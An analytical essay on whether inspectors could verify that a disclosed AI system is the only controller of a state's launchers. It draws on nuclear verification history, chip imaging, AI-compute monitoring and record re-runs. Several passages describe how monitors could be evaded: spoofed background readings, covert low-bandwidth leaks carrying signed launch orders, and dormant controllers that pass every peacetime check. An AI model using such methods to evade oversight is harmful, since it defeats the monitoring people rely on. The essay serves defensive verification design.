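Some changes to a chip leave its visible layout the same. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by altering only the dopants, the impurities that give parts of the silicon their electrical properties. Sugawara and colleagues reported a year later that an electron microscope can detect these changes. But inspectors have to photograph a deeper layer of the chip, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

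These results are encouraging for launchers. A firing computer only has to check signatures and send a signal, so the two states could agree on a small, simple chip made with an old process, like the chips on which Puschner and colleagues' method found every change. The machine that runs the disclosed system needs far larger and more modern processors, which would be much harder to examine for a hidden circuit that could leak the signing key.

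Comparing images of a chip with its design can show that the two match, but it cannot expose a back door that was already in the design. To find one, the verifier's engineers would have to study the design itself, which is another reason to keep the design simple. Imaging a chip this way also destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer from it that the chips still in the launchers are the same.

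### How long would it take to cheat?

Even if every launcher passes inspection, the host state still owns the launchers and can rebuild them after the inspectors leave. Wiesner doubted that the locks of 1962 could fully defeat a group that had seized a weapon. A host state is better placed than such a group to get past a lock, because it has the drawings, the spare parts and the engineers who built it.

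If a self-destruct mechanism ruined the warhead when someone opened the firing computer, the state would lose a weapon with each failed attempt at tampering. But the state's engineers would know how the mechanism worked and could practise on spares, or build new launchers without it.

The design makes cheating slower. Suppose a team of technicians needs two days to replace the lock on one launcher, and the host state has 20 such teams. Converting all 1,000 launchers would take 100 days. A government that wanted a second command path during a two-week crisis could not convert its whole arsenal in time, but it could convert 50 launchers in five days, and 50 nuclear missiles would be enough for a devastating attack. The relevant delay is therefore the time needed to convert the smallest useful force, which may be very short for nuclear weapons.

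Signed orders would therefore be most effective against people who lack the state's resources. A rebellious general with a loyal brigade could no longer send an order that the launchers accept. To get around this, he would need specialists, equipment and several undisturbed days at each base, and some of the people he asked might report him. The government could order the same work openly within its own ranks, but the work would still involve hundreds of technicians and take launchers out of service, which a rival might notice.

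A state could avoid this delay by preparing a second control path before the first inspection. If every launcher left the factory with a hidden firing circuit, the general staff could begin using it within minutes. The verifier therefore needs inspectors who can open launchers before the commitment begins, and some way to detect work on them afterwards.

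## Can inspectors show that no second system exists?

Inspectors can test whether the host state's declaration is correct by opening a declared launcher, tracing its wires and reading its list of keys. To test whether the declaration is complete, they have to search for an undeclared command system without knowing where it is, what it looks like or whether it exists. Nuclear inspectors have done both kinds of work for decades, and their worst failures have been in checking completeness.

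### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check the amounts. Until the 1990s the inspectors concentrated on declared facilities, so they could confirm every figure in a country's declaration without learning about a laboratory it had left out. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that it had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities.

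Governments responded by strengthening the rules. States that accept the Additional Protocol also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as buildings next to their nuclear facilities. The protocol also makes it politically much easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites, although they often depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify them. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but it has faced few known attempts at serious cheating. The record also leaves out any secret facility that nobody found, which can make the system look more effective than it is.

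Nuclear inspectors can track the rare materials that bombs require, but a second command system needs no rare material. As Baker explains, obtaining suitable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and both materials are fairly rare and emit radiation. If inspectors can account for the material, they have largely accounted for the bombs. A second command system may need only a radio, a code and an officer.

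### Counting South Africa's uranium

South Africa probably told the inspectors the truth about its bomb material and still had trouble proving it. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the country had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. By the time its safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991, it had melted down their uranium. An account published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes the result as hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, cast into ingots and locked in a safe. Inspectors could easily weigh the ingots, but it was hard to determine whether South Africa had made any others.

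To answer it, they worked out how much the country's enrichment plants had produced. Natural uranium contains a small and nearly constant share of uranium-235, the form that these bombs needed. An enrichment plant sorts uranium so that some of it has more uranium-235 and the rest has less, but it doesn't create or destroy any. Over any period, therefore,

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted waste + losses.

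If South Africa had left a batch of enriched uranium out of its declaration, the outputs it declared would have added up to less than the uranium fed in.

At first the figures did not balance at either of the country's two plants. The team made four more visits, questioned officials and examined many thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material, was shut down. They also received technical reports on unusual chemical losses that had reduced the pilot plant's output. The gap there shrank until the team found it "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent. By September 1993, after 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, the gap at the other plant, which made uranium that was not enriched enough for bombs, was still unexplained.

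This was close to the best case for an inspector. South Africa had given up its weapons and let the team into every facility it asked to see, including some that the government had not listed, but the evidence was still incomplete. Officials had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme. They also finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents on 23 March 1993, the day before the president publicly disclosed that it had existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that South Africa had still not published its exact stocks, and expected questions about the weapons complex to remain until it was completely open.

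A host state could not offer inspectors a similar calculation for command authority, because authority is not conserved as uranium is. A president can give a general the power to launch without reducing anyone else's power, so there is no shortfall elsewhere for inspectors to find. At most, inspectors could account for physical parts, for example by comparing the number of firing computers a factory made with the number installed in launchers. That might reveal spare computers, but it would not reveal an extra copy of a key.

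### An empty bunker in Switzerland

Inspectors have also practised showing that something is absent. On 8 March 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and its partners held a mock inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. In the scenario, described in *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023), the United States and Russia have agreed to move their shorter-range nuclear weapons from military bases to central stores, and inspectors visit a base to confirm that its weapons are gone.

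The host submits a diagram of the site, and the inspectors compare it with satellite images before they arrive. At Menzingen, the images showed several structures that were missing from the diagram, so the inspectors knew to examine them closely. Once the inspectors name the site they want to visit, the host must lock it down until they arrive. The inspectors then choose buildings to search and use radiation detectors on containers that might hold a weapon.

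One test counted neutrons, which plutonium emits. If the detector records B neutrons from the surroundings in a set time, the inspectors treat any count from a container above

R = B + 4√B

as an anomaly. For one container, B was 13 in 150 seconds, so R was 28 after rounding up. The detector counted 45. The container apparently held nothing suspicious, and the extra neutrons had leaked from the bunker next door. The inspectors had taken their background reading outside because they could not move the container, so they had missed the leak.

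A dishonest host could use the same weakness to hide a weapon by placing a radioactive source near the detector during the background reading and removing it afterwards. If the source raised B to 100, the threshold would rise to 140. The researchers note this risk and suggest that inspections may need extra safeguards, since the host controls the surroundings.

The Menzingen method covers only sites that the inspectors already know about. Podvig calls it a "very difficult problem" to confirm that a whole country has no nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need the right to visit virtually any facility. He thinks a short list of sites is enough for his scenario because he assumes both countries would store their weapons responsibly, in dedicated, guarded sites that satellites can recognise. Secret launch authority doesn't need a dedicated site. Eisenhower's advance instructions to his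 commanders would have fitted in an office safe, and an unused launch code emits nothing that a detector could pick up.

### Searching for hidden computers

If the second controller were another AI, inspectors could look for the computers it runs on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts the IAEA's approach to computing by dividing the task into four checks:

1. Organisations used their declared computing in the way they said.
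2. The models, data and code involved comply with the rules.
3. Known data centres did no undeclared work as well.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of AI chips.

The first two checks test whether the declaration is correct, and the last two test whether it is complete. A cheating state needs to get past only one of them and would choose the easiest, so the arrangement is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

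The paper proposes several ways to find undeclared computing. In known data centres, inspectors could install devices that record a sample of the traffic between chips, or sensors that measure how much power the chips draw. They could then check whether the declared work accounts for all the traffic or power use. To find hidden data centres, inspectors could track AI chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, with help from satellite images, whistleblowers and spies.

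These methods were designed for uses of AI that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as training a leading model. A command system could be far smaller. A single server with eight AI chips can run many large models, and in a data centre with 10,000 chips it would hold 0.08% of them. Power sensors with a 1% margin of error would not detect it, a weakness the paper acknowledges. The paper describes traffic recorders and security features built into the chips as more promising, because they might reveal even small uses, but only on chips that have them. Tracking chips from the factory would also work poorly for a small system, since the paper suggests exempting people who own only a few chips and predicts difficulty tracing those sold before tracking begins.

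A host state might have bought its eight chips years before signing any agreement. It might also not need them at all, since a simple fallback controller could run on an ordinary computer.

If the second controller were a human staff, only interviews, intelligence work and programmes that encourage staff to report violations would be useful. Such programmes might pay rewards and arrange regular private meetings with inspectors. These methods all rely on people, so they work better when more people share the secret. The paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation. A host state would therefore struggle to hide a full alternative headquarters with thousands of officers, but a few commanders with advance orders like Eisenhower's would be much harder to expose. An officer who revealed such orders to a foreign inspector would also risk a charge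 of treason, unless the host state had changed its laws to protect him.

### Following orders back from the weapon

Inspectors could start from the weapons instead of searching the country. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, develops a method of this kind for a different purpose. The method is meant to let inspectors confirm, without reading all of a military drone's secret software, that no AI can fire its weapons.

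His method divides the drone into two kinds of area. "Verification zones" are open to inspectors and include the parts that release weapons. "Quarantine zones" stay secret, and inspectors assume that any of them might contain an AI. The inspectors trace where the weapon-release parts get their instructions. If an instruction to fire can come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection. To make it pass, engineers can disconnect the zones or link them only through a "verification checkpoint", a short program that blocks unauthorised instructions. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a secret navigation program but block its orders to fire.

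Mittelsteadt wants inspectors to trace the order to fire back to a human. Inspectors could trace orders in the same way to prove exclusivity, but an order that could come from a human, or from any program except the disclosed system, would be a violation. His quicker test, which is to look for AI chips in the weapon-release parts, would no longer help, because a switch operated by a general doesn't contain one.

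The method fits well with launchers that accept only signed orders, where the checkpoint is the program that checks signatures. The inspectors would need to see the igniter, the wires leading to it, the firing computer and its list of keys. The host state's radios, relay stations and headquarters could stay secret, because whoever controls them cannot forge the disclosed system's signature. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the secret signing key exists only inside the disclosed system's attested hardware, and whether it does depends on how the host state created the key.

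This approach covers every kind of second controller. A rival AI, a general or an automatic station like Perimeter would have to get a signal to the igniter, so the inspectors don't have to guess which of them the host state might be hiding. They need to examine about a thousand launchers and a bunker instead of a whole country.

Dividing weapons into zones would still take years. Mittelsteadt expects that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide neatly, and that states would have to make the changes gradually as they build new ones. The host state could also alter a weapon after the visit. He suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the inspected code to compare with the code they find next time, or attach a monitor that senses the faint radiation a processor gives off as it runs. Neither method would necessarily reveal a battery and a switch wired straight to the igniter. Tracing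 orders back to the disclosed system also wouldn't expose officers who feed it false reports to provoke it into launching.

The most serious gap is that inspectors can trace inputs only for the weapons they know about. Launchers missing from the declaration could take orders from anyone, so the verifier now has to search for hidden weapons instead of hidden controllers.

Inspecting the weapons' inputs could remove much of the problem for a commitment covering missiles in silos, but would leave most of it in place for one covering every armed drone. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that missile silos are large, stay in one place and look unlike most other structures. The history of missile treaties is also encouraging. Podvig notes that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, START and New START gave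 inspectors no right to search undeclared places, yet neither side tried to conceal sites that it should have opened to inspection. Drones are much harder to count because a state can build them in ordinary workshops and store hundreds in a warehouse, and some civilian models can carry explosives.

### Sixty launchers out of a thousand

Opening every launcher would be slow, so inspectors would probably choose some at random. Suppose that k of the N declared launchers are irregular, meaning that they would obey a second controller, and that the inspectors open n of them. If they always recognise an irregular launcher, they find at least one with probability

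P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only regular launchers. With 1,000 launchers, the results are:

| Irregular launchers | Chance of finding one if inspectors open 60 | Chance if they open 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 27% | 95% |
| 1 | 6% | 45% |

A sample of 60 launchers would probably reveal cheating if the host state had converted 50, but if it had converted only five, the sample would usually miss them all. Five could be enough if they carried nuclear warheads. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the inspectors would have to open about 450 launchers, nearly half the force.

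The inspectors could instead make repeated visits. Ten separate random samples of 60 launchers would also have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five irregular launchers, provided the same launchers stayed irregular throughout. A host state that knew when the inspectors were coming could remove the extra switches first, so the inspectors would have to choose launchers without warning and, as at Menzingen, have the host state lock them down at once.

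The table also assumes that inspectors never overlook a hidden circuit. If they recognised only half of the irregular launchers they opened, a sample of 60 would have about a 79% chance of exposing the cheating when 50 launchers were irregular, and about a 14% chance when five were. Inspecting fewer launchers more thoroughly might therefore expose cheating more often than inspecting many quickly.

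### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose the verifier begins the wider search, for a second command system of any kind, thinking there is a 20% chance that one exists. Suppose also that its inspectors would find an existing system 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of a second system falls from 20% to about 9%. In 100 host states like this one, 20 would have a second system, and the inspectors would find 12 of those and miss eight. The 80 states without a second system would also pass, so eight of the 88 states with a clean result would have one.

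In general, if p is the initial probability and d the chance of detecting a second system, a clean result lowers the probability to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The probability of a second system stays well above zero because inspectors would often find nothing even if the host state were cheating. To lower it from 20% to 1% in a single inspection, they would need about a 96% chance of finding a second system if one existed. In the earlier arming game, a remaining probability of 9% would be barely tolerable if the verifier lost 30 units in a hidden attack, but far too high if it lost 100.

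More inspections help only if they can find what the previous ones missed. If each had an independent 60% chance of finding a second system, a second clean result would lower the probability that one exists to about 4%, and a third to less than 2%. But the chance might be 60% because inspectors can find an extra data centre or a rewired launcher and can never find a copied key. In that case, a hundred more clean results would leave the probability at 9%, because every visit would miss a copied key.

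A host state that knew the inspectors' methods would choose the kind of second system they were least likely to find. Suppose they would find a hidden data centre 95% of the time but a general with secret launch authority only 10% of the time. A state that wanted to cheat would use the general, so the inspectors should take 10% as their chance of detection. A clean result would then lower the probability that a second system exists only from 20% to about 18%. The inspectors would gain more by improving their chance of finding the general than by searching harder for data centres.

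False alarms, like the one at Menzingen, also weaken the evidence. If inspectors wrongly accused one honest state in ten, an alarm in this example would mean a 60% chance that a second system existed. That would justify further investigation by the verifier, but would hardly justify abandoning a treaty or mobilising its forces.

Experienced negotiators have not usually demanded certainty. Mittelsteadt quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who thought verification effective if it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Daley likewise says of AI agreements that "we will not prove the negative", and wants monitoring to reveal serious cheating while the other side can still act. Inspectors would struggle to meet even this standard for hidden launch authority. A secret missile build-up takes months or years to benefit a state,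 which gives its rival time to notice, but a general who already has a working code needs only minutes to use it.

### When inspection helps the enemy

In early 1963 the Soviet Union was willing to allow three inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts, seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious places, where they might also spy. The two governments did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert.

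Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state that sees enough to know whether its rival is complying may also see weaknesses it could exploit in a war. This problem is worst when the state can't monitor its rival from outside and inspectors must enter places that contain permitted activities as well as banned ones.

A command system meets both conditions. Satellites cannot detect keys or wiring, and the launchers that inspectors would open are weapons the host state depends on. Inspectors looking for a second firing circuit could also learn which radio frequencies the launcher receives, how its warhead arms and how to disable it. This problem hardly arose at Menzingen because an empty bunker contains no weapon to keep secret. The treaty in that scenario would therefore not require either side to disclose the number, types or design of its weapons.

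Daley argues that secrecy and suspicion can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. AI could speed up the cycle, because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data. A state therefore has to consider what its rival might learn from existing records once it has more capable AI.

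Secrecy also makes a state's refusal to cooperate weaker evidence of cheating. According to Podvig, inspections rarely if ever uncover a violation directly, and the most reliable indicator has been a state's refusal to cooperate or explain itself. That indicator works if honest states usually cooperate. Suppose a state with a second command system would refuse an inspection 80% of the time, but an honest state would also refuse 40% of the time to protect its secrets. If the verifier initially thought there was a 20% chance of a second system, a refusal would raise that estimate only to 33%.

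Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict by designing checks that reveal little beyond the answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes jointly guarded computers that can take in the inspected state's confidential data but release only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail". A related technique, which relies on security features in the chips, is already in limited use. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group. Two states might use similar methods to check a launcher's software without showing it to foreign engineers.

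Cryptography could also hide the locations of launchers that inspectors don't visit. The host state could write a record for each of its 1,000 launchers, containing the serial number, the location and a long random number, and give the verifier only the hashes. The verifier would pick 60 hashes, and the host state would reveal the matching records. The host state could not change a record after seeing the choice, because the hash would no longer match, and the random numbers would stop the verifier from guessing the other 940 locations. But this method would not reveal a launcher that the host state had left off the list, because that launcher would have no hash to pick.

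Baker argues that methods like these could reduce secrecy concerns about AI to a level that states have accepted before. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Daley is more cautious. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and he considers it unproven that monitoring AI computing could meet this standard against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but a whole treaty would involve many more. Its safeguards also could not control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

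A host state might prefer to decide what to reveal. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* summarises a 2025 proposal by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig for "demonstrative verification", in which a state tries to prove its compliance to an international audience without waiting for a treaty. The state would follow a detailed procedure, rely on open data and perhaps invite independent observers. It could use this method to show that declared launchers reject a general's orders. The method would be less convincing as a search for undeclared launchers, because a state hiding them would choose where the observers went.

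No technique can hide the conclusion the host state is trying to prove, which is that only the disclosed system can launch. A verifier convinced of this also knows that destroying or jamming that system would disarm the host. Copies at several sites would make an attack harder, but the verifier would still learn from a successful inspection how many machines it had to destroy.

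## Can the forces' behaviour show which system commands them?

Inspectors who open a launcher learn which orders it could accept. A verifier could also compare what the disclosed system orders with what the forces then do. If a missile brigade moves without an order from the system, either something went wrong or the order came from elsewhere. This comparison could expose a general, a rival AI or an automatic station, and it reveals less about a weapon's design than taking the weapon apart. But it works only after the forces have acted.

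### Sealed records of each attack

The idea comes from proposals for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Such a treaty would still allow drones that people operate remotely, and the only difference between a legal drone and an illegal one might be the software. Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and proposes checking after an attack whether a human ordered it.

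In their scheme, the state records and keeps what the drone's operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to both sides, stores a hash of this record along with the time of the command. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits. If they later ask about an attack, the state has to produce a record that matches the hash, so it cannot edit the video first.

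A second glass box on the weapon logs the time of firing. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash to this box too. The command must be timed before the shot, and the console's hash on the weapon shows that the console and weapon were in contact. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that inspectors wait until the records no longer matter to the fighting, perhaps for several months, and then choose attacks at random or because they look suspicious.

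A log that only the disclosed system wrote and signed would be much weaker evidence. *Hearsay* (2026), which sets criteria for auditing AI agents' records, does not count such a log as tamper-evident. It requires that an outsider be able to check the log against something the agent's software did not write, such as a second party's log. The box on the weapon could provide such a record if the host state could not write false entries in it. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

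Investigators can also look for clues outside the records. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or swarms too large for human operators to coordinate. These clues help distinguish machines from people, but would rarely help distinguish the disclosed system from a second AI. Wreckage could be more useful. Kallenborn notes that a downed drone with no apparent means of receiving remote input probably acted on its own. An undeclared receiver could suggest an undisclosed source of commands. But military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

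### Running the commander again

If a human gave the order, investigators can only watch the video. If a program gave it, they can run the program again. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this to let rival states check what each other's AI data centres are doing:

1. Small devices called network taps copy all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI computers. They send the verifier only hashes, while the owner keeps the traffic itself.
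2. The owner writes a list of what the traffic was, for example a request to a particular model and the model's reply.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. The owner, the verifier and a third party each trust at least one of these computers.
4. The computers check the traffic against the hashes, run the declared model again on the same input and compare the result with the recorded reply.
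5. They release a verdict only if they all agree.

The owner fails the check if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. If the model gives a different reply, the parties investigate, because the owner may have lied about which model it ran or there may have been a technical fault. They also investigate if the computers disagree.

The comparison is difficult because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya argues that a re-run can still match exactly if the owner records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips and how many requests they processed together.

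A verifier could combine the two schemes to check military orders. This is an inference, since Cankaya's system is for data centres and Gubrud and Altmann's is for finding human operators. It might work as follows:

1. Taps record every report the disclosed system receives and every order it sends, and the verifier gets the hashes.
2. A sealed recorder on each launcher or vehicle logs the orders that arrive and the actions that follow.
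3. The verifier picks a sample of actions, such as launches, troop movements and changes of alert. It takes some from the recorders and some from its own satellites and radars, in case the recorders have left something out.
4. For each action, the host state produces the order behind it, which must match a hash and be older than the action.
5. The isolated computers run the disclosed code again on the reports it had received and check that it gives the same order.

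The verifier has to start from the forces' actions and check that the system ordered each one. If it started from the orders, it might find that the forces had carried out every one and still miss an attack that the system never ordered. Checking the orders as well could reveal one that nobody carried out, which might mean that someone can block the system. That matters if the host state's commitment is a threat.

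A long run of clean checks would make it very unlikely that a general was running the forces from day to day while the disclosed system issued orders that nobody read. It would also address the problem of TEE_HEE's outside language model, because a different model would be unlikely to produce the same orders every time. But a re-run cannot show that the reports the system received were true. If officers had fed it false news of an invasion, the re-run would produce the same order to counterattack.

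Cankaya assumes that the owner can reach the monitored computers only through a tapped link. His design tries to keep hidden leaks below a few thousand bits per second, because reaching zero would be much harder. Such a leak may be too slow to help much with secret AI work, but it could carry a launch order. At 1,000 bits per second, about a second would be enough for a 512-bit digital signature and a few hundred bits giving the launcher, target and time. A second controller could also avoid the taps by reaching the launchers over its own radio. Only the recorders on the weapons could then detect its orders, and they would miss a switch wired straight to the igniter.

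### Orders that nobody else would give

Obedience to routine orders is weak evidence of who is in command. If the disclosed system tells a patrol to continue and the patrol does, a general may have told it the same thing. The verifier would learn more from an order that a general would be unlikely to give. If the system orders an armoured brigade to leave a tense border within two hours, and the verifier's satellite images show it leaving, the brigade is evidently receiving the system's orders and, at least that day, following them.

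The two states could agree on a list of safe test orders and have the disclosed system pick from it using a random number to which both contribute. That way, the host state could not tell its commanders beforehand which orders to expect, and the verifier would not be commanding its rival's army. The system's code would need a test mode, and the verifier would have to make sure that nobody could use that mode to order a real attack.

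Even a test that requires a sacrifice does not rule out a second controller. The general could tell the brigade to obey the machine until further notice, and the withdrawal would harm a dishonest state as much as an honest one. A better test would harm a dishonest state more. For instance, the system could order the old headquarters to stop transmitting for a month while the forces carried on as usual. This would cause little trouble if the headquarters no longer mattered, but a lot if it was still secretly running the forces. The test would not detect a headquarters that was only waiting in reserve.

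Unannounced tests can also frighten the rival they are meant to reassure. After a NATO exercise in November 1983, Soviet defence minister Dmitry Ustinov warned that such exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment". According to the National Security Archive (2018), senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its exercises that autumn as cover for a first strike. Announcing a test would therefore not remove the danger, because the host state could still use it to move forces into position.

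An outsider may also misinterpret a test. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly ordered a nuclear alert. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret it as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War, and judge it ineffective and dangerous. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that the editors of the State Department's official history found "no definitive explanation" for the alert in the documents. A verifier could at least compare the behaviour it observed with the disclosed system's orders.

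### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose the verifier checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds that the disclosed system ordered all of them. If the forces deviated from its orders in a fraction p of cases, the probability of 300 clean checks would be

(1 − p)^300.

This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The verifier can therefore be 95% confident that the deviation rate is at most about 1%. By Cankaya's figures, 1,000 clean checks would lower this limit to 0.30%, and 3,000 to 0.10%.

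But the limit applies only to conditions like those in which the verifier made its checks. A fallback controller that waits for war never deviates in peacetime, so it passes every check, and it might then take over completely in the first hour of a war. The table shows what 300 clean checks would tell a verifier that initially thought there was a 20% chance of a second controller:

| Behaviour of the second controller | Chance that it passes all 300 checks | Probability that it exists after 300 clean checks |
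|---|---|---|
| Interferes in 1% of cases | 5% | 1.2% |
| Interferes in 0.1% of cases | 74% | 16% |
| Does nothing until war | 100% | 20% |

In the last case, the verifier has learned nothing, and a million more peacetime checks would leave the probability at 20%. The 1% limit applies to wartime behaviour only if the forces behave in war as they do in tests, and the two states disagree about whether they do.

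The verifier could try to make its tests more like war, for example by having the host state switch off the disclosed system for an hour. A fallback controller that responded to silence alone might then activate and be detected. Perimeter would have stayed hidden, because it also required a message from the general staff and signs of nuclear explosions. A general with secret launch authority would stay hidden too, unless he believed that a war had begun. A test realistic enough to convince him might lead him to launch.

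Even forces with no hidden controller can behave differently in battle than in tests. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and a naval investigation partly blamed the stress of combat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the General Accounting Office complained in a report that operational tests of the ship's Aegis air defence system had lacked that kind of stress.

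Cankaya's scheme is designed to deter cheats who want to stay hidden. He cites work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This should discourage a state from using a second controller in peacetime. But a state that is about to launch a surprise attack no longer needs to hide that controller, and the verifier will learn about it from the attack.

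The host state could also switch off the recorders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if devices in military systems only verify, a state can stop the verification and break its commitments at any moment. The paper suggests that verification might still last if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops. Devices that enforce a rule, such as a launcher that rejects unsigned orders, would give a stronger guarantee about the future.

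### Does an unused command path decay?

A defender of behavioural evidence could reply that the host state would have to rehearse any command path it meant to rely on, and that somebody might notice. Gubrud and Altmann argue similarly that autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing in autonomous mode to be militarily useful, and that such testing would be hard to hide on a large scale. Kallenborn adds that a military must fit such weapons into its doctrine, training and organisation, all of which can leave evidence.

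This reply is strongest against a second AI that has to coordinate a whole army. Its builders would want to test it on real units, which would then be carrying out orders that the disclosed system had not given. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect inspections and national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat. With nuclear weapons, however, a general would need only one working code and a few crews to pose such a threat.

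The general's crews would also stay in practice without secret rehearsals, because they would carry out the disclosed system's orders with the same launchers and most of the same procedures as his. This routine work wouldn't cover his own part, such as sending a message with a copied key, but he could practise that on a spare firing computer in a locked room. Cankaya likewise expects cheats to test their attacks in secret on replicas of the verification equipment.

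Outsiders may see a rehearsal without understanding it, as happened with the 1984 test of Perimeter. Suppose a host state rehearses its second path twice a year, and the verifier has a 5% chance of noticing each rehearsal. Over ten years, the verifier has a 64% chance of discovering the path if it understands every rehearsal it notices, but only about a 10% chance if it understands one in ten.

Decay makes an unrehearsed controller less dangerous. If it had a 50% chance of working, a 20% chance that it existed would mean a 10% chance that the host state could use it. A state planning a surprise attack might not rely on a controller that works half the time. But a state that wanted a last resort after losing its disclosed system might, since it would otherwise have no controller.

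### Accidents that look like cheating

Armed forces often depart from their orders without obeying anyone else's. During the 1969 nuclear alert, according to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, American commanders resisted some of the president's orders, ignored others and carried out many only in part. They carried out some orders more vigorously than necessary because this suited their own organisations. A verifier comparing orders with actions would have found many mismatches, although no rival headquarters was in charge.

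Routine work can look even more suspicious. Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts an episode from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, an Atlas long-range missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a scheduled test. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it, but still launched the test missile as planned, at 4 a.m. on 26 October, without further orders from Washington. A host state's forces might also go ahead, without further orders, with a test scheduled before the disclosed system took command.

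The Vincennes case shows how much records can settle about an incident. The crew believed that a fighter was diving towards them, but it was an airliner, and the ship's own radar showed it climbing. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the captain had asked about the aircraft using a tracking number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft had been descending at 7,500 feet, but Time reported that the recorded data showed it climbing at 12,000 feet.

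The recordings corrected the official account and helped to explain the mistake, but Cox writes that Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate. They had some grounds for distrust, since Crowe had also wrongly said that the ship was in international waters, and the Navy at first withheld the fact that it was not. If Iran had held hashes of the recordings since the day of the attack, it could have checked that nobody had altered them, but the hashes would not have shown what the captain intended.

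If the disclosed system were in command, re-running it on the same data could show whether its own code had caused a mistaken attack. If it had confused two tracking numbers, for example, it would presumably do so again. The verifier would then know that no second controller had ordered the attack, but also that the system it was relying on could attack by mistake.

In a large war, a few unauthorised attacks could go unnoticed among ordinary failures. Suppose that, on average, 20 of every 1,000 attacks have no matching order because of damaged recorders, lost messages and human error. If a hidden general ordered five more, the expected total would rise to 25, but errors alone would produce 25 or more about one time in six. Cankaya worries that a cheat could blame such mismatches on malfunctions, but an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. He wants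 the parties to test for typical errors beforehand and to agree on increasingly thorough investigations that end in a finding of either error or malice.

Such an investigation could take months, which may be acceptable after a single drone strike. But after an unexplained missile launch, the verifier might have less than half an hour to decide whether it was an accident or the first use of a second controller.

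## Can humans keep an override without voiding the commitment?

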